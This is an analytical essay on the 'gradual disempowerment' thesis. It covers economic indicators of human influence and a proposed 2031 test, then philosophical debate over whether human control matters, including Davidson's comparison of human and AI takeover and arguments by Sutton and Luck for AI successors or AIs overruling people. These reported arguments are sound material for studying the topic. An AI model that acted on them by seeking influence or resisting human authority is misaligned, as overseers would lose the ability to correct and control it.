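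Labour's share can fall while pay and hours worked both rise, although Raymond Robertson, a labour economist, told Fortune (2026) in January that a falling share must come from either "falling earnings or falling numbers of people". In the year to the third quarter, hourly pay rose by 1.0% after inflation and total hours worked rose by 0.2%, but labour's share still fell, largely because output per hour grew by 2.1%. If this is disempowerment, it is relative, because workers' total pay rose but by less than output.

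Much of the decline is also too old for AI to have caused it. Labour's share was 63.9% at the start of 2000, according to the newsletter Popular Information, and Fortune gives an average of 55.6% for the present decade. The drop from the 2000 figure to the 2020s average makes up about three-quarters of the fall since 2000, and generative AI came into wide use only partway through the 2020s. Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity* attributes the recent part of the decline to immigration enforcement, corporate tax cuts and policies hostile to unions. These figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

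Revisions may erase small changes. The record low that the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* lasted only until the next release. Since the lowest value is now 53.0%, the Bureau must have revised the second-quarter figure up by at least about 0.2 points. It will publish a revised third-quarter figure on 8 December.

### Consumer spending and AI investment

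Consumer spending was 67.7% of GDP in the second quarter of 2024 and had barely changed for a year, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product*. It also kept up with the economy in the third quarter of 2026. The Bureau's *Personal Consumption Expenditures* series implies that spending grew at an annual rate of about 5.9%, before adjusting for inflation. GDP grew by 5.6% on the same basis in the estimate published the same day as that series, but the Bureau's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) later raised this to 6.2%.

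Firms seem to depend on consumers as much as ever, which seems to count against the thesis, but the consumers they depend on may be changing. Over the year, consumer spending rose by about 6.1%, while total pay in non-farm businesses rose by only about 4.7%. The rest of the growth must have come from other sources, such as government pay, savings or investments. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, attributes the growth in consumption to rising share prices. If he is right, influence over what firms produce is shifting from people who live on wages to people who own shares.

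Consumer spending's share of GDP has also changed a lot for reasons unrelated to AI. It rose from 74% in 1929 to 81.8% in 1932, then fell to 62.7% in 1941, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The share rose during the Depression because investment fell even faster than consumer spending, not because Americans gained influence.

AI investment as a share of GDP is harder to measure, because economists have to decide which spending to count. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn uses investment in computers and software as a stand-in. He finds that this investment added about as much to growth in the third quarter as imports of computers and chips subtracted. His figures don't separate out the construction of data centres and power stations, and they include software unrelated to AI.

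*US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, and spending on software at 9.6%. These growth rates are large, but they don't show investment as a share of GDP. The closest available figure is a projection from the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation. In its central case, reported in EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026), the United States spends $10.3 trillion on AI infrastructure from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP. That spending includes data centres and power systems, so the figure isn't comparable with Chinn's measure.

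AI investment, under any definition, is money that people spend on AI, so it is weak evidence of what AI decides. It is relevant to the worry that AI might outbid people for scarce resources. Investment in housing fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter, and Rainey says that data centres were squeezing out home building. Baker cites reports that businesses in several parts of the country can't find construction workers. He mentions the deportation of workers as another cause, and higher interest rates have probably also discouraged building. In any case, people run the companies that are bidding for these resources, so home buyers are losing out to other people.

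### White-collar jobs, code and web text

A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described in Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs, which could explain why Armstrong and Shah found no significant layoffs linked to AI at the companies they studied.

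The report names AI as a possible cause and is probably right not to go further. The figure of 1.5 million depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued, which becomes harder to defend each year. The fall of 700,000 doesn't depend on any trend, but it began in the spring of 2023. ChatGPT was then only a few months old and few firms had reorganised their work around it, so AI may have prolonged the decline rather than started it.

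The best recent figure on code comes from one company, Google DeepMind. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports the company's statement that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Someone could use this report to argue that people have lost most of their influence over code, if influence is measured by who writes it, or that they have kept nearly all of it, if influence is measured by how many changes they take part in.

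The 88% may overstate human influence, since "steer" could mean anything from designing a program to telling the AI to try again. The remaining 12% is equally ambiguous, because those changes may be trivial and engineers may be able to reverse them. A single figure from one laboratory also can't show a trend across the software industry. It could become a useful indicator if several companies published it every year using the same definition, and also recorded what happened when the human and the AI disagreed.

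AI's share of web text is even harder to measure, because nobody records who or what wrote most web pages. Estimates rely on software that guesses authorship from the text. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of human pages and misses 5% of AI pages. If AI wrote half of all pages, the detector would flag 50% of pages, which matches the true share. Suppose AI's share later rises to 60%, but AI has learned to write more like people and the detector now misses 30% of its pages. The detector would then flag only 44% of pages, so the improvement in AI writing would make AI's share appear to fall when it had risen.

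### Legislatures, courts and agencies

The most serious gap in current figures is in government. Moon and Boudreaux wrote in April 2026 that there are no widely accepted metrics for tracking the erosion of human decision-making. Albania has given a formal role to an AI system, Diella, and Kazakhstan has done the same with SKAI, but two appointments are too few to establish a trend.

Counting the courts or ministries that use AI would not fill this gap, because a court that uses AI to transcribe hearings would count the same as one that uses it to draft judgments. Nor would a count distinguish a legislature that uses AI to summarise letters from voters, which could make its members more responsive, from one that uses it to decide which amendments members see.

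A random sample of decisions each year would be more useful. For each decision, researchers would record who drafted it, whether anyone with the authority to refuse it examined it, and whether an objection changed it. Many agencies already keep records of appeals, so the effect of objections would probably be the easiest to record. But the success rate of appeals, like the override rate, can fall because decisions have improved, so researchers would need independent experts to decide which objections were valid.

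### Three explanations for the same figures

At least three explanations fit the figures. Under *extension*, AI is a tool that lets people do more of what they want. Under *concentration*, the owners of AI companies and a few other people gain influence at everyone else's expense. Under *transfer*, influence passes from people to AI systems, as gradual disempowerment predicts. The table shows what we would expect to see under each explanation.

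| Indicator | Extension | Concentration | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Could rise or fall | Probably falls | Falls |
| Consumer spending as a share of GDP | Little change | Little change if the rich spend their gains | Falls |
| AI investment as a share of GDP | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| White-collar employment | Could rise or fall | Probably falls | Falls |
| AI-written share of code and web text | Rises | Rises | Rises |
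| AI use in legislatures, courts and agencies | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| How often valid objections from staff and the public change a decision | Steady or rises | Falls | Falls |
| How often executives and ministers succeed in changing what an AI does | Steady | Steady | Falls |

AI investment, AI authorship and AI use in government can't help distinguish between the explanations, because they would rise under all of them. A fall in labour's share of income or in white-collar employment is only weak evidence against extension, since AI could make workers more capable without raising their pay as fast as their output. Consumer spending's share of GDP is less useful than it looks, because an investment boom would reduce it whoever was in control.

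Researchers can tell all three explanations apart by reading the last two rows together. If objections from ordinary people stop working but a minister can still change what the AI does, the minister has gained influence. If the minister's instructions stop working too, influence has passed to something other than people.

Even if human influence has fallen, it might not have passed to AI. Suppose a chief executive tells the firm's purchasing AI to favour local suppliers, then withdraws the instruction because cheaper rivals are taking the firm's customers. Competition forced the reversal, as it often did before there was any AI. Kulveit and colleagues would still count this as part of their mechanism if AI had made the competition harsher. A researcher could check whether it had by comparing what it costs a firm to overrule its AI with what it used to cost to overrule its human purchasing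 department.

Of the explanations, transfer has the least support in current figures. The rise in real pay fits extension, and the growth in profits fits concentration. Profits rose by $206.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after rising by $384.0 billion in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Only DeepMind's figure of 12% of code changes bears directly on transfer, and the company could presumably undo those changes. But nobody has collected the two indicators that would best reveal a transfer, so the current lack of support is only weak evidence against it.

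The explanations can also be true in different places, or one after another. A firm's owners might use AI to take decisions away from their staff, then grow so reliant on it that they can no longer make those decisions themselves. The figures would then look like concentration for years before they looked like transfer.

### A test with numbers and dates

A test should be definite enough that the claim could fail it. In the version below, researchers would compare the latest American figures with averages for all of 2031. The thresholds are illustrative, and no source proposes them. For a real test, experts would need to argue about the thresholds before anyone saw the results.

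| Indicator | Starting value | Supports the thesis | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income in businesses outside farming | 53.0% (third quarter of 2026) | 48% or lower | 51% or higher |
| Consumer spending as a share of GDP | 67.7% (second quarter of 2024) | 63% or lower | 66% or higher |
| White-collar employment | Level in late 2026 | At least 3 million lower | No lower |
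| Valid objections from staff and the public that change a decision | To be measured in 2027 | Down by a third | Down by less than a tenth |
| Attempts by executives and ministers to change what an AI does that succeed | To be measured in 2027 | Down by a third | Down by less than a tenth |

The economic thresholds must be strict enough that existing trends alone would not meet them. Labour's share has fallen by 10.9 points since the start of 2000, or about 0.4 points a year. At that rate it would reach about 51% in 2031 even if AI changed nothing. At the past year's pace, it would reach just under 49%. To reach 48% by then, it would have to fall even faster.

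The investment boom is the main rival explanation for a fall in consumer spending's share of GDP. If AI infrastructure took an extra 3.6% of GDP and all of it came out of consumption, the consumer share would fall to about 64%, slightly above the 63% threshold. A loss of 3 million white-collar jobs in five years would be about three times as fast as the decline since April 2023, which has been about 200,000 a year.

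The last two indicators measure control more directly and would need a fixed sample of agencies and companies. Researchers would submit objections that independent experts had judged valid, including some about planted errors, and record the outcome of each. They would also ask the people in charge to make real but harmless changes to what an AI does, such as altering the order in which it handles cases, and check a month later whether the changes had lasted.

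The result would support gradual disempowerment if both control indicators and at least two of the three economic ones crossed the thresholds in the "supports" column. If valid objections from staff and the public failed more often but executives and ministers could still change what the AI did, the result would support concentration instead.

The strongest evidence against the thesis would be people keeping their control while the economy needs them much less. If labour's share fell to 45% and white-collar employment fell by 5 million, but valid objections still changed decisions as often as they did in 2027, that would contradict the central claim that institutions stop serving people they no longer need. Norway's experience with oil suggests this could happen, but Norway still needs most of its people to work. Because institutions may change slowly, a fair test would wait five years after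 the economic thresholds were crossed, so this kind of refutation could come no earlier than about 2036.

If none of the economic indicators changed, people would still be needed, so the central claim would remain untested. That outcome would be evidence only against forecasts that AI would replace people by 2031. Kulveit and colleagues give no such date, so critics could fairly ask them for one.

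Culture is missing from the table because the obvious indicator, AI's share of what people read and watch, rises under all three explanations. This is a weakness because the thesis covers culture as well as the economy and the state, so a passing result would support only part of it.

Several indicators moving together are stronger evidence than one, but only if they don't share a cause other than AI. Suppose each of the five indicators has a 20% chance of crossing its threshold for reasons unrelated to AI. If the five are independent, the chance that both control indicators and at least two economic ones cross is about 0.4%. If a single cause, such as a government hostile to unions and appeals, made all five cross together or not at all, the chance would be 20%.

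Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing industries that adopted AI early with similar ones that adopted it late. If labour's share fell just as fast in industries that hardly used AI, taxes, immigration policy or weaker unions would be better explanations. The comparison would be imperfect because AI could reduce pay even in an industry that doesn't use it, for instance if office workers who couldn't find jobs looked for work there.

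### A decline is not a permanent loss

No falling trend can establish that a loss of influence is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate two quantities that are easy to confuse. One is how much influence people have at a given time, which they write as *H* and place between 0 and 1. The other is the probability that people will avoid losing their influence permanently, given some process such as the handover of public administration to AI:

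*Q* = P(no permanent loss | the process happens).

Suppose *H* is 0.3 in two countries, so people have little influence in either. One country still trains officials who can do the work, owns its own records and holds elections that could reverse the policy. The other has dismissed its officials and runs everything on a foreign company's system. *Q* might be 0.9 in the first country and 0.2 in the second, even though every current measure of influence is the same in both. These numbers are examples, because Sienicki and Sienicki offer *H* only as conceptual shorthand, with no calibrated scale.

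For disempowerment to be permanent, they require that people have lost meaningful influence and have permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. They describe four steps from delegation to this outcome: AI takes over important decisions, people's influence erodes, the means of restoring it disappear, and the loss becomes permanent. They insist that each step needs its own evidence. The test for 2031 covers only the first two steps.

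This is a useful discipline, but nobody could fully meet the standard it sets. To prove that a loss is permanent, a researcher would have to show that people will never recover, and failing to recover by any particular date doesn't show that. Sienicki and Sienicki make this point about the collapse of civilisations, and it also applies to influence. Governments would have to act on an uncertain estimate of *Q*, and by the time the estimate was certain it would be too late to use it.

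An attempt to take decisions back from AI would come closest to direct evidence. Moon and Boudreaux think organisations would need to keep their expertise, institutional knowledge and means of deliberation to do this. A failed attempt would be a serious warning, though it might only show that the organisation needed more time or money. A successful attempt would prove less than it seems to, because a tax office that ran without AI for a week might have relied on retired staff who won't be available in ten years, or on other agencies whose AI was still running. If every agency had to do the same at once, the country might not have enough trained people.

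### What a flat trend would show

If the indicators stay flat until 2031, supporters of the thesis can reasonably say that the loss will come later. In their own model, wages rise before they collapse, and a board can go from safe to powerless with one appointment. But this reply sets no date by which the loss must appear, so supporters could still give it in 2041 or 2051.

A short calculation shows how much a flat trend should change anyone's mind. Suppose that someone thinks the thesis has a 50% chance of being true. They also think that, if it is true, there is a 30% chance of a clear decline by 2031, and that if it is false there is still a 5% chance of one for other reasons. If no decline appears, the probability that the thesis is true becomes

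(0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95),

which is about 42%. If a decline does appear, it becomes about 86%. An early test can therefore support the thesis strongly but can only weaken it slightly.

This result is lopsided only because of the assumption that a decline might well come late. Someone who thought there was a 90% chance of a visible decline by 2031 if the thesis were true would have to lower their confidence in the thesis from 50% to about 10% if none appeared. Supporters can make their claim easier to refute by stating their own estimate of that chance in advance.

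They could also tie the deadline to what AI does instead of a calendar date. For example, they might predict a clear loss of control within five years of AI doing half of all paid office work. Slow AI progress would then delay the test without counting for or against the thesis. Measuring AI's share of that work would still be hard, for the same reasons as measuring who wrote a piece of code.

### When indicators become targets

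Publishing a test also gives people a reason to game it, a worry Douglas raised in his list of research projects. Each of these indicators could be gamed. A company that had to report how many code changes involved a human could require an engineer to click a button on every one, which would raise its figure from 88% to 100% without giving anyone more influence. Employers could keep up the count of white-collar jobs by giving other workers office titles. A government could keep labour's share up by subsidising jobs in which people approve whatever an AI decides.

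Moon and Boudreaux suggest that bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat the human composition of decisive groups as one dimension of AI risk. That would encourage organisations to collect the data, but also to appoint humans who never object. The indicator would be least reliable in the organisations with the most to hide.

Indicators that depend on outcomes are harder to fake than those that count people. To score well on valid objections, an agency has to change decisions that someone shows to be wrong, which is most of what the researchers wanted. The agency could still learn to spot the researchers' objections, as reviewers can learn to spot planted errors, but an independent body could make this harder by sending the objections through ordinary claimants and changing their content every year.

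Some secrecy would help too, but it conflicts with the need to fix the test in advance. If researchers kept the indicators secret, critics could suspect them of choosing whichever ones gave the result they wanted. Researchers could publish the thresholds and general method now, and leave the particular cases with an auditor who releases them only after the results are in. Economic statistics can't be protected this way, because agencies publish them every quarter and governments already have many reasons to try to influence them.

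## Whether human influence matters if people's values are bad

Even if a test proved that people had lost influence to AI, someone could still ask why it mattered. People have used their influence to start wars and keep slaves, and AI systems might use it better. Some writers value human influence because it gives people the chance to choose a good future. Others care only about how good the future is, whoever brings it about. Still others think people lose something when they lose influence, however well everything turns out.

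### Influence as a means to a good future

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that people don't have to know today which future would be best, as long as they keep control and can choose it later. If it would be wonderful to fill the universe with new kinds of minds, people who had kept control could decide to do so, but without that control it would happen only by luck.

This is an argument from option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose a future run by people is worth 60, and a future run by AI is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing. Handing control to AI now is worth 50 on average. If people first learn which it would be, they can hand over control only if it is worth 100, and the average rises to 80.

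Bad values weaken the argument in two ways. They make a future run by people worth less, and they may lead people to keep power when they ought to give it up. Suppose the human future is worth only 30, and let *r* be the chance that people refuse to hand over even though AI would do better. Keeping control is then worth

½ × [(1 − *r*) × 100 + *r* × 30] + ½ × 30 = 65 − 35*r*,

which is more than 50 only if *r* is below about 43%. The argument can therefore survive fairly bad values, but not a stubborn refusal to let go. It also assumes that people can learn what an AI's rule would be like before they hand over, and that they don't do something irreversible in the meantime.

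Duvenaud expects that without human control, competition would select for growth, and the default result would be "locust-like beings" that want growth for its own sake. Sight, memory and communication would survive because they help any competitor, but children's laughter, family farms and particular languages probably would not unless somebody protected them. If he is right, an unplanned future is worse than a coin toss, worth much less than 50, and people with quite bad values might still do better by keeping control.

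However, competition has also produced things that people value. Duvenaud himself credits it with the freedom and private property of Western states. Nobody has yet been able to test whether competition would still produce such things once growth no longer depended on people.

Wiblin objected that if some things are good whatever anyone believes, AIs might pursue them after people had lost control, and the result could be good even if no human had endorsed it. Duvenaud agreed that this was possible, but he thought AI successors would pursue growth by default, much as evolution operates without regard to morality, so any moral truth that people had found would still need protecting. This is a good reason to doubt that competition will reveal what is right, but it doesn't show that people will find it. If people permanently imposed a mistaken morality, no one could later correct it.

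Wiblin also raised the possibility that AIs will have preferences and wellbeing. If most people ignored these and used AIs purely for their own purposes, human control could mean mistreating an enormous number of beings indefinitely. Someone who expected this might want AIs to take over.

Duvenaud replied that it would be a happy coincidence if giving up control were the best thing to do. Human civilisations produced slavery without anybody planning it, and AIs left to compete might create other AIs and treat them just as badly. This is a convincing argument against letting competition decide, but a less convincing one against deliberately handing power to AIs that people had chosen for their values. Wiblin pointed out that some people might side with such AIs over humans they disagreed with. Duvenaud said that would depend on whether those AIs were still competing with others, because their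 values would then keep changing too.

### People who would welcome AI successors

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who helped found reinforcement learning, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI, or people augmented with AI, will inevitably succeed humanity. He gave four reasons: no government or consensus unites humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

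The last step seems the least certain, since the cleverest people don't usually run countries. Even if all four steps are right, they show only that succession will happen. Sutton accepts that it could go well or badly, but encourages people to think positively about it. In his account of the universe, dust formed stars, stars formed planets, planets produced life, and life is now producing things that are designed rather than copied. "I think we should be proud," he said. In *The future of AI*, a talk he gave in February 2026, he said people should embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

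Sutton thinks people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring or as strangers. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, answered that kinship isn't enough, since the Nazis were human and nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them. Sutton replied that most people already have no say over nuclear weapons or nation states, and that he is open to change because he thinks the present situation is "pretty bad". Patel pointed out that Russians under the last tsar also had good reason to want change, but would have been wise to ask what kind before they agreed to the revolution. Patel's argument is stronger, because wanting something better than the present doesn't justify accepting any change at all.

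Sutton also said that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This condition may rule out much of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. A firm that replaces its staff with AI because its rivals have done so has little choice, and its staff have none. So someone could welcome AI successors and still object to gradual disempowerment as a way of getting them.

Others defend a transfer of power on the more modest ground that it would help people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. It argues that not handing control to AI that shares human aims could be a "grave mistake", and that doing so could increase people's effective control of their situation. In its profile of the problem, 80,000 Hours says that some forms of disempowerment "could look like a utopia", with happy people in a society that benevolent AIs manage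 expertly. It adds that humanity might one day gladly leave the future to worthy descendants. 80,000 Hours worries instead about an unintended handover that few people would endorse, for example to AIs that have no conscious experiences.

Duvenaud suspects that many people who say they don't mind who inherits the Earth have not thought about it for long. He used to feel relaxed about some other race running the planet in a thousand years. Then he remembered that he has children, who will probably have children of their own, and asked himself on which day somebody would kill, starve or replace them. His example shows that an abstract preference can change when people fill in the details. But it is an objection only to successions that harm somebody, and a population that slowly chose to have fewer children might never face such a day.

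### Human and AI takeover

If human control matters only for its outcomes, it is worth having only if people would do better with it than AI would. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which Forethought calls a rough research note, Tom Davidson asks whether it would be worse for an AI to seize the world or for a person or small group to seize it with AI's help.

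Davidson expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average human does. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and everyday life still does. But developers can watch an AI throughout its training and try to reward only good behaviour.

Even if AIs have better values than humans on average, an average AI or human wouldn't seize the world, and the AIs that would could have worse values than the humans who would. Suppose three equally common kinds of human score 30, 50 and 70 for their values, three equally common kinds of AI score 0, 80 and 100, and only those scoring below 40 would seize power. The AIs average 60 and the humans 50, but the AI that takes over scores 0 and the human who takes over scores 30. Davidson thinks AI values may well vary more than human ones, because people know much less about what future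 AIs will want.

Davidson gives two reasons why this may not settle the matter. An AI might seize power because its training failed to make it accept human authority, even though its other values were fairly good. And a person who would seize control of the world is likely to be unusually self-obsessed, and may also be vengeful or sadistic, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. However, a ruler who already had everything would have less reason to hurt people. Davidson also expects developers to train future AIs largely on automated tasks that reward getting things done, and such AIs might waste much of the future on projects that people would find worthless.

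Overall, Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people had already concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. Neither side has much evidence. Davidson starts from how pleasant AI models were in early 2025, but behaviour in conversation is a weak guide to what a system would do with unlimited power.

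The comparison also applies only partly to gradual disempowerment, where nobody has to seize power. AIs would gain influence because firms and governments found them useful, so they would be selected for competitiveness rather than willingness to break rules. That might favour dependable AIs at first, since customers want products they can trust, but Duvenaud worries that it would eventually favour growth. Davidson's argument still undermines any simple preference for human control. If the only alternative to AI rule were rule by a very few people, someone who cared about outcomes would need to know who those people were before choosing between them.

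### Control over others

Another doubt about human control concerns the AIs themselves. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, points out that writers on AI usually treat control as good and its loss as bad, although people don't think this about control in general. Many philosophers have considered self-control good in itself, whereas controlling another adult, as a slave owner does, is bad in itself.

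Whether human control of AI is good may therefore depend on what the AI is. If a hospital's AI is an extension of the hospital's agency, controlling it is a kind of self-control. But if an AI were a person, people would face what Nyholm calls a control dilemma, because losing control of the AI might be unsafe and keeping control of it might be wrong.

Nyholm himself doubts that robots will ever have minds like ours. He worries more about what controlling them would symbolize. A robot that looks and behaves like a human represents one, so wanting to control it completely represents something ugly, even if the robot feels nothing. He suggests that companies avoid making humanlike robots unless they have a very strong reason. This advice doesn't apply to most of the systems that matter for gradual disempowerment, since an AI that sets prices or drafts laws doesn't need to look human.

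Chin and colleagues describe a reply by Vacek (2023), who suggests that people should want considerable but limited control over AI. Complete control would defeat the purpose of having an intelligent system, and considerable control over other people is often acceptable. For example, an employer can require staff to do their work properly but shouldn't tell them what to believe. The reply removes the dilemma for an AI whose position resembles an employee's. But employees can resign, and their employer didn't design what they want, so the comparison may not hold for the AIs that would have the strongest claim to be persons.

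If some AIs turned out to be persons, a fall in human influence could be good. When a country frees its slaves, the owners lose a lot of influence, and hardly anyone today would count that against emancipation.

### Freedom and the kindly master

So far, human influence has been treated as valuable only for its results. The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to value it even if the results are no better. He belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy (unrelated to the US Republican Party). In this tradition, a person is free only if nobody dominates them, and one person dominates another by having the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices.

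The test case is a slave who does as he likes all day because his kindly master never gives an unwelcome order. Pettit says this slave is not free, because he does as he likes only for as long as the master allows it. He would count as free if freedom meant only that nobody gets in your way. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, describes Pettit's similar example of a horse whose rider lets it wander wherever it wants but still holds the reins.

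In Pettit's account, a government can have power over people without dominating them, and so leave them free, if it has to track their interests as they see them and they can effectively contest its decisions. He also proposes an "eyeball test", in which free people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery.

Much research on AI safety tries to ensure that a superintelligent AI would be kind to people. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that kindness isn't enough, because "the pets of kind owners are still pets". Even an AI that consulted people before every decision would dominate them if they couldn't stop it. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, but he doubts that they could overthrow a superintelligence. He adds that people ruled by one would have to keep guessing what might displease it, which would make it hard to plan their lives.

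On the republican view, Duvenaud's condition that people would approve of how an AI had run things isn't enough, because it also matters what would happen if they disapproved.

Luck doubts that domination is always bad, and his main example concerns a humanity with terrible values. People develop a friendly AI that cannot act against their interests. Its inventions make them rich and decadent, and to protect their luxury they attack every alien civilisation that might become a rival, until they have destroyed or enslaved all other sentient life. In a second version, the AI can overrule people and stops the attacks. Luck thinks this second future is clearly better, even though the AI dominates humanity. He concludes that people should want as much freedom as possible, but not so much that nobody could stop them when stopping them would be right.

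He supports this with two comparisons. First, parents have much unchecked power over their children, and taking it away would probably harm the children more than leaving it in place. Second, anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument ought to hope that God doesn't exist, since God could overrule anybody. People who would welcome a God must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises.

Luck's example works because he stipulates that the AI is right. Real people would have to decide whether to give an AI this power before they knew how it would judge, and Luck isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler. A republican can also object to the first version of the example on grounds of domination, because the aliens are at humanity's mercy. That objection is a reason to check humanity's power over others, but it doesn't require giving humanity a master. A court, for example,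 can stop a government from harming a minority without ruling the country.

Someone who values people having a say for its own sake could deal with bad values as democracies do. Democracies limit what a majority may do to others, but they let everyone vote without examining their morals, including people whose opinions most of their neighbours find appalling.

### What people will pay to decide

Some evidence suggests that people value making decisions for its own sake. In 2014, the economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz published an experiment designed to separate this value from the practical benefits of being in charge. Participants could keep the right to make decisions about a project or hand it to a partner. Whoever held the right also chose how much effort to put in, and more effort made success more likely. Each participant who started with the right stated the minimum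 effort their partner would have to put in for them to give it up.

That answer identifies two gambles that the participant values equally, one in which they keep the right and one in which they give it up, with different chances of success. Later, the researchers offered the same gambles without the decision rights and measured how much money each was worth to the participant. If people cared only about the money, the two values should have been equal.

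Suppose a participant would give up the right to decide only if their partner's effort reached a certain level, at which keeping the right and giving it up seemed equally good. Without the right attached, the gamble from keeping it was worth 45 points to them, and the gamble from giving it up was worth 54. The right itself was therefore worth 9 points to them. Bartling, Fehr and Herz found that most participants valued the right beyond what it earned them. A dislike of risk can't easily explain the difference, because it would affect both stages.

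However, wanting something for its own sake doesn't make it good. A tyrant might pay a fortune to keep making everyone else's decisions. The experiment shows that people who lose control over decisions may lose something they care about even when their income rises, and measures of living standards would miss that loss. Deciding how much weight to give it requires a moral judgment.

### From persons to humanity

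Neither Pettit's theory nor the experiment extends easily from individuals to humanity. The participants were deciding about their own projects and money. Someone who would pay to choose their own job might pay nothing for humanity to make the final decision about settling other galaxies, in which their own part would be tiny. Researchers could study this by asking people to choose between a human committee and an AI, knowing that both would produce the same results. If people paid for the committee even when they weren't on it, that would be evidence that they valued human control as such.

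On Pettit's account, each person's freedom depends on what people can do together. No single citizen can remove a government, but citizens are free because enough of them acting together could. If AI made that impossible, every individual would become less free, including those who never took an interest in politics. So humanity's influence can matter even if humanity is not itself a person with its own dignity.

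The same reasoning gives little support to human control by a few people. If one person commanded every AI, a human would still be in charge, but everyone else would live under a master. Whether that master was human would make little difference to a typical citizen's freedom.

Non-domination also has trouble with the central case of gradual disempowerment. Domination requires an agent who could interfere at will. If competition drove the process, people could lose their influence over where society was heading without any such agent existing. A republican theorist could reply that firms and agencies dominate the people who depend on them, which would often be true. But if those firms and agencies had no more choice than anyone else, it would be more accurate to say that people had lost power than that they had lost freedom in Pettit's sense.

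### Which losses are bad

Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss that people might suffer. In *domination*, AI systems have illegitimate power over people. He mostly discusses cases where they use this power, whereas for Pettit having it is enough for domination. In *incapacitation*, people lose the ability to build a good life, for example because they can't get food, shelter or friendship. In *disenfranchisement*, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

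People can lose power in one sense without losing it in another. A basketball coach has a lot of power over the team, but the players accept it and it helps them, so Bales doesn't count it as domination. He also imagines that people keep the Earth and flourish there while AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Nobody is incapacitated, but humanity is largely disenfranchised because it has no say in most of what happens.

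Bales leaves open how bad each loss would be. The answers below depend on why somebody thinks influence matters.

| Loss | If influence is a means to a good future | If only outcomes count | If having a say matters in itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domination | Bad, because the AI could block a better choice | Bad only if the AI uses its power badly | Bad even if the AI is kind |
| Incapacitation | Bad, because people who are struggling to live can't steer anything | Bad, unless other beings gain more than people lose | Bad, because people lose control of their own lives |
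| Disenfranchisement | Bad, unless people chose it knowing what would follow | Depends on what the AIs build | Bad if a say in civilisation matters as well as a say in one's own life |

Nearly everyone would therefore object to incapacitation, the closest of Bales's categories to absolute disempowerment. Some people who care only about outcomes might accept it if the AIs were numerous and happy enough, but few would say they accepted it for their own children. People disagree more seriously about disenfranchisement. In the galaxy example, Sutton might consider the outcome a triumph, Duvenaud would ask whether people had chosen it, and Sparrow would ask whether the AIs could take the Earth back whenever they liked.

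The reason for valuing human influence also affects which measure to use. Someone who cares about domination has to find out what an AI could do if it tried, because an AI with power over people might behave just as well as one under their control. Someone who cares about option value would look mainly at whether changes can be reversed. For someone who cares only about outcomes, influence is at most an early warning, and statistics on health, happiness and the treatment of AIs would matter more.

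### A loss and a catastrophe

Whether human influence fell is a separate question from whether the fall was a disaster. Suppose that humans' share of all influence drops from 100% to 60% in two countries. In one, an AI-run administration has displaced a cruel dictator, and ordinary people live much as they please. In the other, another has displaced an elected parliament. Bales similarly notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from a loss of democratic control.

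The two questions also need different evidence. A researcher can show that valid objections no longer change decisions without judging whether the decisions are good. Calling this a catastrophe requires at least one further premise, such as that competition will lead to terrible outcomes, that people would have chosen better, or that nobody should have a master. Sutton could accept every figure in a test and still reject all three premises. Douglas treats the case for AI successors as a moral question somewhat outside the scope of the original paper, and expects it to become "a messy cultural battleground" before long. Among the reasons not to worry, 80,000 Hours lists the argument that a disempowered future might be as good as any other, or nearly so.

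In practice, it can be hard to separate the question of whether people have been disempowered from whether that is bad, because the word "disempowerment" sounds like an accusation. Bales says he has this difficulty with the galaxy example, where the worse one thinks the situation is, the more reasonable it seems to call it disempowerment. A neutral term such as "reduced human influence" would help researchers report a result without appearing to condemn it.

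The answer may also depend on when someone asks. Bales considers a society in which AIs have moral status and greatly outnumber people. Once that society existed, it might be fair for the AIs to have most of the influence, just as it is fair for a majority to outvote a minority. That doesn't mean people today should want to create it. They can still decide whether to make those AIs, which have no claim to a vote until they exist.
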